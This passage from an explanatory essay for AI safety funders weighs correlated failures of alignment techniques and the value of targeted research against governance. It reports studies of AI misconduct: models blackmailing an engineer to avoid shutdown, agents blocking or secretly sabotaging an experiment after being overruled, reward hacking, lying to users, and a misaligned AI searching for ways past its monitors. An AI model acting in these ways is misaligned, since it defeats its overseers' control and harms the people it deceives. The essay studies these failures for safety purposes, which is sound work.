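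Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They picked seven that could affect many techniques at once. Developers may be unwilling or unable to accept the "safety tax", which is what they must give up to make a system safe, often some of its capability. AI may become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps. Models may begin pretending to be aligned early in training. They may also collude with each other against the people overseeing them. Narrow training may cause broad misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment. Judging a piece of work may be about as hard as doing it. Finally, models may generalise badly, behaving well in training but dangerously elsewhere.

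In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai judge the technique vulnerable to the condition.

| | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
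| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |

These entries are reasoned judgements, and nobody has measured how often the techniques fail under these conditions. Dung and Mai asked whether each condition would undermine the way each technique is supposed to work. For example, they judge RLHF vulnerable to very high capabilities because people cannot accurately rate work far beyond their own skills. They think RLHF is safe from collusion because the ratings come directly from people, but that RLAIF is vulnerable because the system giving the ratings might cooperate with the one receiving them. Debate is meant to work with superhuman systems, but they doubt that it would do so indefinitely,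 since gorillas could not judge a debate between humans in any format.

Some entries rest on very little evidence. To decide whether RLAIF prevents emergent misalignment, Dung and Mai needed to know whether OpenAI had used it on the models in the original experiments, but that information is not public. They inferred that RLAIF probably would not help because it changes a model in much the same way as RLHF. Their prose also disagrees with their summary table in places. They describe iterated amplification as potentially vulnerable to deception and collusion in the prose, but mark it as safe from both in the table. They call capability growth a failure mode for Scientist AI in the prose, but leave this unclear in the table. The table has 27 vulnerable pairings out of 49, and following the prose would raise the count to 30.

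These discrepancies don't change the main pattern. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to bad generalisation, and capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment and hard evaluation each affect at least four. The three cheapest methods, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, have almost identical weaknesses because they all fit into the standard way of training models. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to all five conditions that affect RLHF. Adding them to RLHF might make failure less likely under a given condition, but the combination would still be vulnerable to all five.

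Other pairs overlap much less. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, bad generalisation. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI also share only one in the table, the safety tax. They are technically very different, but if companies won't accept slower or less capable systems, nobody will use either.

When two techniques share a weakness, their failures can be strongly correlated or only fairly weakly correlated. Suppose a dangerous condition arises in a fifth of possible futures, and two techniques each fail 2 percent of the time without it. Suppose also that their failures are independent apart from the effect of this condition. If each technique fails 30 percent of the time under the condition, learning that one has failed raises the chance that the other has too from 8 to 24 percent. If each fails 90 percent of the time under the condition, the chance rises from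 20 to 83 percent. Both cases would have the same entries in the table, so a funder cannot use the table to estimate the shared fraction of failures in the beta-factor model.

Dung and Mai's choice of techniques probably makes the overlap look larger than it would be in a full set of protections. They considered only methods that try to make a system safe through training or design, and left out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which they describe as promising additions because they work so differently.

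### What Dung and Mai would fund

Dung and Mai recommend both shared investment and targeted research. They regard Scientist AI and iterated amplification as promising on paper, and Scientist AI as more practical because it does not depend on people breaking down every task. Private companies are unlikely to accept the safety tax for either, so they suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to pursue them. They also think it is crucial to increase willingness to accept the tax through political action. Political influence over the course of AI development could be enormously valuable too, in their view, because capability jumps threaten most of the techniques.

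Their other recommendations concern particular techniques and problems. They want much more research on fitting debate into standard training, with representation engineering as an additional layer. Leading companies could do this with their existing infrastructure. But nobody has shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art general system, or that a small amount of it would prevent early deception. They also call generalisation from alignment training one of the most pressing research areas, because only Scientist AI seems to avoid the problem.

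Combining techniques may be difficult in practice. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering can be used on a model that has already acquired most of its abilities. But debate and iterated amplification assume that a system learns its abilities and its alignment together, and Scientist AI would need a new architecture and training method. Dung and Mai therefore see some value in keeping methods in reserve. If models began to seriously resist being shut down, for instance, developers could switch to a training method that made this less likely.

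### One narrow change, many bad behaviours

Emergent misalignment is the clearest experimental evidence that very different behaviours can share a cause inside a model. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. As Dung and Mai describe the experiment, the researchers took mainly OpenAI models that had already gone through standard alignment training and trained them further on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The models then began to behave badly in many areas unrelated to code.

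*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B, using risky financial data instead of code. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 percent. Its score on MASK, a test designed to separate honesty from accuracy, fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

The researchers then tried to reverse the damage without retraining the model. They had identified a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty in the original, well-behaved version, and they pushed the damaged model's activity in that direction as it ran. Two versions of this method raised its honesty score well above the starting level, to 79.4 and 74.6 percent, but reduced its rate of misaligned answers only to 24.2 and 20.8 percent.

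This is a form of representation engineering, which Dung and Mai had predicted could protect models from emergent misalignment. The experiment partly supports their prediction. It also suggests that this correction does not reach a single cause shared by all the bad behaviours, because honesty rose above its original level while about half of the other misconduct remained. A different correction might do better. Still, correcting towards honesty reduced misaligned answers in general by 40 to 50 percent, which is some evidence that improvements can spread from one behaviour to others, as damage does.

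Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared a model's internal activity before and after narrow training, both on prompts like those in the training data and on unrelated test questions. The changes on the two sets of prompts overlapped moderately to highly, which would help explain why training on one topic affects answers about another. Dung and Mai cite earlier work that traced the effect to internal representations linked to "evil" personas, which models learn during pretraining.

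However, Zhang and colleagues found that some questions produced much worse answers than others, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict which ones. They also tried different learning schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well with less general harm, but found no strong examples. Behaviours therefore seem to be linked closely enough that one mistake in training can damage many of them, though not all by the same amount.

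For a funder, a result like this can favour targeted research, because a single project that finds a way to catch harmful training data, or reverse its effects, would protect many behaviours. But all of these behaviours belong to one model, and the experiments do not address whether people will be able to oversee a much more capable system or whether companies will adopt the methods that work.

### Whether safety scores rise together

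If good behaviour had one main driver, models that did well on one safety test should do well on the rest. But scores might also rise together because more capable models do better on tests of every kind. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) made this concern prominent. As summarised in *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), its main result was that many safety tests correlated strongly with general capability, so companies could present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. There were exceptions even then, including a test of power-seeking and unethical behaviour in text-based games, on which more capable models tended to do worse.

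Petrova and Burden's study is the best evidence for a common driver. They tested 24 models on 904 realistic scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including flattery, manipulation, sabotage and acceptance of correction. Many scenarios applied pressure over several conversational turns. In one, a user mentions experience with a startup accelerator to get the model to withdraw its accurate criticism of a business plan.

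About 95 percent of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and the average was 0.54. A single factor accounted for 60 percent of the variation in scores, eight times as much as the next factor. Petrova and Burden suggest that training on one property may therefore transfer to others, and that developers may not need to address every dimension of alignment separately. The exception was self-preservation, which was almost unrelated to the common factor and which they think may need targeted work.

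The common factor also had a correlation of 0.72 with an index of general capability across the 19 models that had both figures, so capability could account for about 52 percent of the factor. Since the factor explains 60 percent of the variation, roughly 29 percent of all variation is then shared between behaviours and unrelated to capability. That is still substantial, but much less than 60 percent.

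Some of the remainder may come from the study's method. A single AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored all the conversations. Its scores correlated well with human raters' (0.84) in a check of 50 scenarios, but it and the raters rarely agreed on which specific faults a model had shown. If its scores partly reflected the general tone of an answer, they would make different behaviours look more closely related. Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that they had fewer models than behaviours, so the factor may not be stable, and that developers may be applying similar training to many behaviours at once.

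Studies that combine tests from different sources find less agreement. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety tests and looked for common factors among the 134 with complete results. One factor explained 47 percent of the variation and fitted the data poorly. Three factors explained 77 percent: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

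They also found that some kinds of success conflict. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 for the two main tests of harmful requests. A developer who makes a model stricter can therefore improve its score on one safety test while lowering its score on another. The two behaviours share a cause here, but acting on it doesn't help a developer improve both.

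Other comparisons point the same way:

- *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four tests covering three kinds of risk. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, so there was no sign of agreement at all.
- *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 tests. Capability tests that were supposed to measure the same concept ranked models similarly, but safety tests that were supposed to measure the same concept did not. The researchers do not conclude that the safety tests are badly made, since many safety concepts may have several dimensions.
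- *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) considered whether four tests could support one overall safety index. With only five models in that analysis, the estimated reliability was 0.25, and the plausible range ran from 0 to 0.88. The data could not distinguish a useless index from a very good one.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models. Petrova and Burden's scores ranged from 2.92 to 4.66 out of 5, and a wide range makes it easier to see that weak models do badly on many behaviours. Among a dozen fairly advanced models, the differences may be too small and specific to show a common factor. Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours were also more alike as tests, because they shared a format, a marking scale and a judge. A common factor seems to exist for behaving well under pressure in conversation, but there is little evidence that it extends to every safety test.

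The link with capability has also weakened since 2024. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) measured a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment in 21 models. Adding 19 more models weakened it to −0.16. Within individual organisations, the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged close to zero. Models of similar capability from different organisations had different safety scores.

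That last result bears most directly on common causes, because it suggests that the developer matters. Petrova and Burden found something similar. The bottom nine models in their ranking all had open weights. Their explanation is that the larger labs probably invest more in alignment training and in deliberate attempts to break their models. But OpenAI's open-weight model came seventh out of 24, so a model with open weights can still rank well. If a developer's effort and skill improve many behaviours together, then competent institutions are a common cause. However, these studies did not measure effort or skill, and developers also differ in their data, methods and customers.

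### Limited capability as a shared protection

All current safeguards may work partly for the same reason, which is that today's models are not capable enough to defeat them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that misalignment in its models was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. It claimed first that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do dangerous things without anyone noticing. It also claimed that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely and that, if it existed, safeguards would probably limit much of the harm.

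METR, a nonprofit in California that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

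If limited capability is what mainly keeps the risk low, the absence of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence that the other protections work, because they have never really been tested. Limited capability could also stop protecting every layer at about the same time, a shared failure that adding more layers would not prevent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

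The margin appears to be shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) also judged that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A model's ability to evade safeguards could grow faster or slower than its performance on such tasks. But if progress in general has doubled its pace, developers who rely on limited capability to keep risk low have less time to find a replacement.

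### When the cause of failure is an adversary

A misaligned AI system might look for gaps in its safeguards. Safety engineers often picture layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening only when the holes line up. In most accidents the holes line up by chance, but an adversary can search for a way through. A sufficiently capable one might defeat every protection at once. This would push the correlation between the protections' failures towards 1, even if engineers had made the protections as different as possible.

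One reply is that the system would not know exactly which protections its developers had installed, and that careful developers could make it hard for the system to find out without setting off an alarm. Some protections also limit a system's capabilities, which leaves it less able to attack the others.

Detection is more valuable against an adversary than in the earlier model, where it only substituted for oversight. Suppose three independent protections each stop 90 percent of attempts, so that one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. A system that could make a thousand attempts unnoticed would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If each failed attempt had a 10 percent chance of triggering an alarm that ended further attempts, the chance of ever succeeding would be only about 1 percent.

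The reply weakens as AI systems do more of the work of building AI. Scripps News reports that Anthropic says Claude increasingly helps the company develop more advanced versions of Claude. A system that writes or tests safeguards will have information about them that an outside attacker would lack. Developers could keep some protections secret from their models, but they would have to build those protections with less help from AI.

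### Correlated failures and correlated successes

This evidence better supports the claim that techniques can fail together than the claim that subproblems will succeed together. If RLHF and RLAIF share the same weaknesses, developers have fewer backup methods for specifying what people want than it seems. But this doesn't imply that developers who solve specification are more likely to solve adoption.

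Several of Dung and Mai's failure modes correspond to subproblems, though. The difficulty of evaluation is a large part of the oversight problem, early deception makes hidden misalignment hard to detect, and developers not accepting the safety tax is a failure of adoption. Bad generalisation corresponds to the subproblem of making trained behaviour hold in new situations. Six of the seven techniques depend on good generalisation, so solving that subproblem would improve the prospects for several others. This favours targeted research on generalisation at least as much as it favours spending on time or talent.

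Correlations between test scores are also an uncertain guide to the value of shared investment, because they are calculated across different models in the same world. The case for shared investment depends on comparing possible futures, such as one in which developers have two years of lead time and one in which they have ten. If every company has only two years, lead time barely varies between their models, so it cannot produce a correlation in their scores even if it determines whether all of them fail. A correlation that comes from differences between companies may also be weak evidence of what an extra year would do for any of them.

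Tests of current models also do not measure important factors such as whether people can oversee a system far more capable than themselves, or whether a company would delay a profitable release. Funders choosing between protections already have good reason to prefer ones that do not all rely on the same training methods. Funders considering investments in time, talent or institutions have to look at how each would help with each subproblem, because the correlations measured so far do not show this.

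## What targeted technical research can and cannot do

A targeted project reduces risk only if it gets through several steps. Researchers must:

1. choose a failure that matters
2. reproduce it in a model they can study
3. try remedies
4. measure whether a remedy works beyond the examples used in training
5. get a developer to adopt it
6. check that it still works in the next generation of models

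The project succeeds only if all six steps do. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole project has a 26 percent chance. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar routine that has become standard at Anthropic. Staff guess the root cause of a failure, run experiments to test the guess, look for a remedy that also works on tests they have held back, and then apply it in a large training run while watching for side effects.

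### Choosing a failure and reproducing it

Choosing which problem to work on is easiest when the failure shows up in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a classifier to look for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in about 38,000 conversations where people asked what to do in their own lives. The classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of them. The rate was highest for spirituality, at 38 percent. The team chose to work on relationships instead, where the rate was 25 percent, because those conversations were more common and contained the most sycophancy overall.

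Researchers cannot rank types of hidden misalignment by counting examples, since a model that conceals its aims would leave few. They have to guess which hidden failures advanced systems will develop, and a project based on a wrong guess may achieve nothing even if every later step succeeds.

Researchers can reproduce some failures by putting an ordinary model in the right scenario. For others, they deliberately train the flaw into a test model. The field calls such models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other species that biologists study for convenience. Since the researchers know the flaw is there, they can tell whether a remedy removes it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, values them as a place to test and iterate, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

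*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) built a test model for reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the trainer did not intend. Llama-3.3-70B was trained on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so honest solutions would fail. The model could still earn the reward by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers into its code, and its instructions hinted at both tricks. In most training runs, the model learned to cheat, and by the end it cheated almost every time. The models that learned to cheat also showed emergent misalignment, behaving worse in unrelated scenarios such as one where they could frame a colleague.

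A test model can mislead researchers if its flaw works differently from the one that real training produces. Jose and Stastny found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misbehaviour. They note that another team found no measurable benefit from the same remedy in its own environments and with other models. Researchers also lack controlled environments that reliably reproduce reward hacking, a gap that *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) identifies as a major obstacle to studying the problem.

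### A failure that training almost removed

In 2025 Anthropic put models from many developers into fictional scenarios where they could achieve their goals only by doing harm. The models often chose harm, and Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* concluded that existing safety training did not reliably prevent this. In the best-known scenario, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter public account of its later work, *Teaching Claude why*.

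Kutasov and colleagues considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was that almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from internet text and fiction about how AI systems behave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

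They then compared several training datasets by measuring the average rate of misbehaviour across scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Dataset sizes are in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
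| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Chats in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Showing the model thousands of examples of good conduct in nearly the same situation achieved little, but showing it the reasons for that conduct achieved far more. The advice chats matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the data, even though the user faced the dilemma in those chats and the AI had no action to take. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour rose to 19 percent when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave.

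Models trained on scenarios like the test scored low on it but did not improve on a separate automated audit of their behaviour. The model trained on advice also scored low, and it did best on the audit's overall measure. Anthropic had used the test-like scenarios in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Training of this kind can be worse than none, because it can leave a problem in place while making the test less able to detect it.

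Anthropic adopted the broader methods for every model starting with Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the blackmail tests. The project therefore got through all six steps for this failure. But the wider problem of AI agents overriding the people they work for remains. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found four new kinds of failure, including helping a user to conceal fraud. In one scenario, an AI agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Five later Claude models blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 39 of 100 runs. They told the team every time, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs.

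The researchers kept adjusting the scenarios until they found interesting failures, so these rates don't estimate how often these behaviours occur in real use. Openly blocking an experiment is also much less dangerous than secret sabotage or blackmail. The training seems to have changed more than one behaviour without giving the models a general respect for their operators' decisions.

### A remedy that later training overcame

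Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewards it for doing so. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested this with a similar approach on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model.

Researchers trained a model to follow five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. The model had no such preferences about America or cheese beforehand, so the last two rules made it easy to see whether the training had worked. They trained the model first on synthetic documents about the rules, then on example answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which an AI judge rewarded it for following the rules. The training seemed to succeed. The model almost always chose the approved cheese, and it no longer answered harmful requests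 disguised as maths problems, as the original model sometimes had.

The researchers then used further reinforcement learning to reward breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded answers to the disguised harmful requests. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers 82 percent of the time, up from 8 percent. The models that had learned the rules reached 60 percent by then and had nearly caught up by step 120. When the researchers kept rewarding good conduct on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65 percent. A model trained without the rule against harm learned to give harmful answers about as slowly, so that rule did not cause the delay.

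In a second experiment, the models practised on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible problems rose from 3 to 38 percent, and the models with rules also learned to cheat. But they kept some of their earlier training, and still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks unlike the coding exercises.

The rules also had an unwelcome side effect. In 92 percent of cases where a model with rules gave a harmful answer, it first reasoned that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model. In one case, the reasoning treated a shiv as just a small weapon. Monitors also caught a smaller share of the cheating by the models with rules.

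This is consistent with the blackmail result. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived reinforcement learning, but they had rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful behaviour. The two teams' findings differ more on whether reasons matter. Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between bare rules and rules with a justification, though the main justification they tried was that good behaviour served American interests. A model might generalise better from reasons that fit together more naturally.

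Jose and Stastny tried to protect a model in advance from the wider misbehaviour that follows reward hacking by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model appeared to accept this view, defending it under hostile questioning and approving of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher in every run (0.37 to 0.55) than in any run of models that had never seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

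Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can teach a model new associations but do not easily override old ones, such as the link between cheating and being a bad character. Whatever the explanation, a developer who relied on the interviews with the model would have adopted a remedy that made the model more dangerous. Before counting a project as a success, a funder should want to see results measured after the kind of training that companies run.

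More examples may not be enough to fix this. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models that learn from a safe teacher with models that learn from one who ignores safety. It reports that both kinds learned their training tasks about equally well, but that safe behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. What counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways, so a model may need a better way to represent that relationship.

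### Adoption and the next model

A remedy developed outside a company has to work in training runs that its inventors cannot see. Tice and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that adding text about well-behaved AI systems to a model's pretraining data improved its alignment. The method looked easy to adopt because most of the benefit came from changing only the last tenth of pretraining, and average performance on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points.

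OpenAI then tried the idea on larger models with much more reasoning training, as described in its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear during the reasoning training and brought no clear improvement on more realistic tests. So a company was willing to test an outside idea, but the idea still failed under these conditions. A version designed for them might do better.

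When a company adopts a remedy, it can be hard to know whether the remedy caused any improvement that follows. To reduce sycophancy, Anthropic studied how users pushed back against unwelcome advice, then used those patterns to create training conversations about relationships. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in this area, and improved on other personal topics too. But many things change between models, and Anthropic says it cannot tell how much the new data contributed.

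Later models do not improve steadily either. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as its most aligned model so far on an automated audit, but two months later its system card for Mythos 5.1 reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks, though still at low rates. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* adds that the model sometimes circumvented restrictions and lied to users. Companies can guard against old failures returning in the same form by repeating old tests on new models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company did this using attacks that had beaten earlier safeguards.

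### What targeted work has in its favour

The clearest advantage of targeted technical research is quick feedback. Kutasov and colleagues could compare many datasets, discard the obvious one and discover that a single editing step accounted for most of the benefit, whereas nobody can rerun a political campaign with a step removed. But fast feedback helps only if success on the test predicts success in the situations that matter. The models that passed the blackmail test did no better on the wider audit, so a team relying on that test alone could iterate quickly in the wrong direction.

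Developers can also use the results without waiting for a law or an agreement between companies. Three million tokens of advice chats add very little to the cost of training a leading model. For such a project to change the outcome, companies under competitive pressure must be able to afford the remedy, and cheap remedies must be enough. Some experts doubt the second condition. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies would need to make their systems millions of times safer and will not do so without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and has written that political will and major investment could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent.

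In the earlier models, a project on the bottleneck can be worth more than a modest improvement to every subproblem. Blackmail was probably not the bottleneck. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says researchers are still working on "easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. If overseeing superhuman systems is the hardest subproblem, a fix for current models' behavior affects the outcome only if it carries over to those systems or helps people oversee them.

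General lessons from specific projects are especially important. The blackmail work produced a much more widely useful hypothesis, that models generalise better when they learn the reasons for good behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which also aimed to reduce agentic misalignment, showed that two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. OpenAI reports that including a small share of training on beneficial traits improved alignment outside the training examples.

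A lesson like this could help with several subproblems, which makes targeted research partly a shared investment. But the lesson has to hold for future models, and the results of Khursheed and colleagues already cast some doubt on whether reasons always help. Negative results are useful too. After *Shallow Beliefs*, developers have less reason to trust a model's professed beliefs as evidence of how it will respond to later training, whatever behaviour they hope to improve.

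### What companies would have done anyway

The most obvious objection is that each project addresses only one of several problems. Dickens makes the same complaint about research on what comes after alignment. Anthropic virtually eliminated blackmail in its tests, but that may make no difference if nobody learns to oversee superhuman systems. The objection is weaker if several teams are working in parallel, since a funder then needs only to support the work that would otherwise be missing.

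Funding a piece of research usually adds little if companies would do it without help. Anthropic reported the blackmail problem, diagnosed it and fixed it with its own models and methods. A foundation that had paid an outside team to find the same fix would have changed little, unless that team had finished much sooner. Companies also have commercial reasons to work on flattery, jailbreaks and cheating in code, because customers notice all three.

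The project described earlier has a 26 percent chance of getting through all six steps. If there is an 80 percent chance that a company would have produced an equally good remedy in time, the project's chance of making a difference falls to about 5 percent. Producing the remedy a year before the company would helps if dangerous systems arrive during that year, but otherwise it mostly saves the company some work.

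Adrià Garriga-Alonso acted on this reasoning and quit an AI safety job. Transformer reports that the researcher saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work because current strategies would be enough. Someone could agree that companies will do the obvious work but doubt that it will be enough. In that case, the best targeted projects are ones that companies have little reason to start, such as work on failures that will appear only in later models, remedies that make models somewhat less capable, and comparisons of several companies' systems, since no company is responsible for its rivals' models.

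Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research described a similar way of choosing projects in a 2023 talk. As one reader interprets it, Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies are not working on yet but will probably recognise by the time they are about to deploy transformative AI. Research done now would then be ready when a company wanted it. This requires a fairly precise prediction, because companies will do the work themselves if they recognise the problem early and will not use the results if they never recognise it.

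### Wei Dai's legible and illegible problems

A remedy that works could also do harm. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, makes this argument in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy a system without solving it.

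If leaders are waiting for researchers to solve the legible problems, solving one brings deployment closer and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or negative expected value, and that the best thing to do is make illegible problems legible. This is almost as good as solving them, because leaders will then delay deployment until someone does. By the same logic, a project can start out useful and become harmful once everyone understands the problem it addresses.

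Dai gave no examples at first, explaining that most readers would fail to recognise a truly illegible problem as a real one. A follow-up post, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, lists several. One is that AI systems may need to be good at philosophy before people can safely rely on them for safety research. Another is the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good.

Several readers challenged what one of them called the "halt assumption", the idea that leaders will stop if they can see an unsolved problem. That reader pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. Dai answered in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that the argument could be restated to cover only problems that would delay deployment. This fixes the logic, but the argument may then apply to few problems.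 Claude 4 was already Anthropic's leading model family when the company published the blackmail results, and OpenAI deployed GPT-5.6 despite finding that it overstepped more than its predecessor. Another reader thought such cases proved little, because current releases are not very dangerous and companies might be more careful with dangerous ones.

The value of a targeted project depends on whether companies would delay deployment until a legible problem is solved. Suppose an illegible problem has a 30 percent chance of being solved, and the project would add 10 points to the chance of solving the legible one. If companies will deploy regardless, the project adds 3 points to the chance of solving both. If they would wait, they will eventually solve the legible problem either way, and the project only shortens the wait. If the lost time reduces the chance of solving the illegible problem from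 33 to 30 percent, the project lowers the chance of solving both by 3 points. With these invented numbers, the project is worth doing only if companies are more likely than not to deploy regardless.

Other replies accepted that legibility matters but drew different conclusions:

- Joe Carlsmith's decision to work on alignment at Anthropic had prompted Dai's post. One reader replied that if Carlsmith did not help to write the document describing how Claude should behave, the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.
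- The same reader argued that the best time to work on a problem may be when it is most legible, because researchers can then demonstrate it in test models and learn from experiments.
- Dai anticipated an objection based on the views of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Aligning current models may be a necessary step towards aligning much stronger ones, so legible work can build the skills that a less legible problem requires. Dai's answer was to ask whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

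John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, worried more about methods than deployment dates. In Wentworth's view, people often make progress on legible problems in ways that make illegible ones worse, and RLHF is the main example. RLHF may train a model to hide faults from the people who rate its answers.

This concern applies however companies decide when to deploy, and experiments on targeted remedies give it some support. Training on scenarios like the blackmail test lowered the score on that test without improving behaviour on the wider audit. Khursheed and colleagues trained models to follow rules, but the models learned to explain away their violations, and monitors caught fewer of those violations. A funder can address this by paying a separate team to check whether the failure is gone or only harder to find, using tests that the remedy's developers have never seen.

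## Buying time through governance

Wei Dai's argument about legible problems depends on when companies deploy dangerous systems, which governance could delay directly. Governments can pass laws or sign treaties that slow AI development, and companies can agree to wait before building the next system. If this works, every team has more time to work on its subproblem. But it requires people to hold back when they have strong reasons not to.

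### What an extra year is worth

Suppose developers must solve five subproblems, each of which takes five years on average. Breakthroughs are unpredictable, so researchers are as likely to solve a remaining subproblem next year as they were this year. The chance that they have solved it by year t is then:

1 − e^(−t/5)

If dangerous systems arrive in five years, developers have a 63 percent chance of solving each subproblem in time. If the subproblems are independent, they have a 10.1 percent chance of solving all five. The table compares an extra year with doubling the speed of research on one subproblem. In the last column, the subproblem with faster research is one that would otherwise take fifty years on average.

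| | All five take 5 years | One takes 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No investment | 10.1% | 1.5% |
| A sixth year | 16.7% | 2.7% |
| Double speed on one subproblem | 13.8% | 2.9% |

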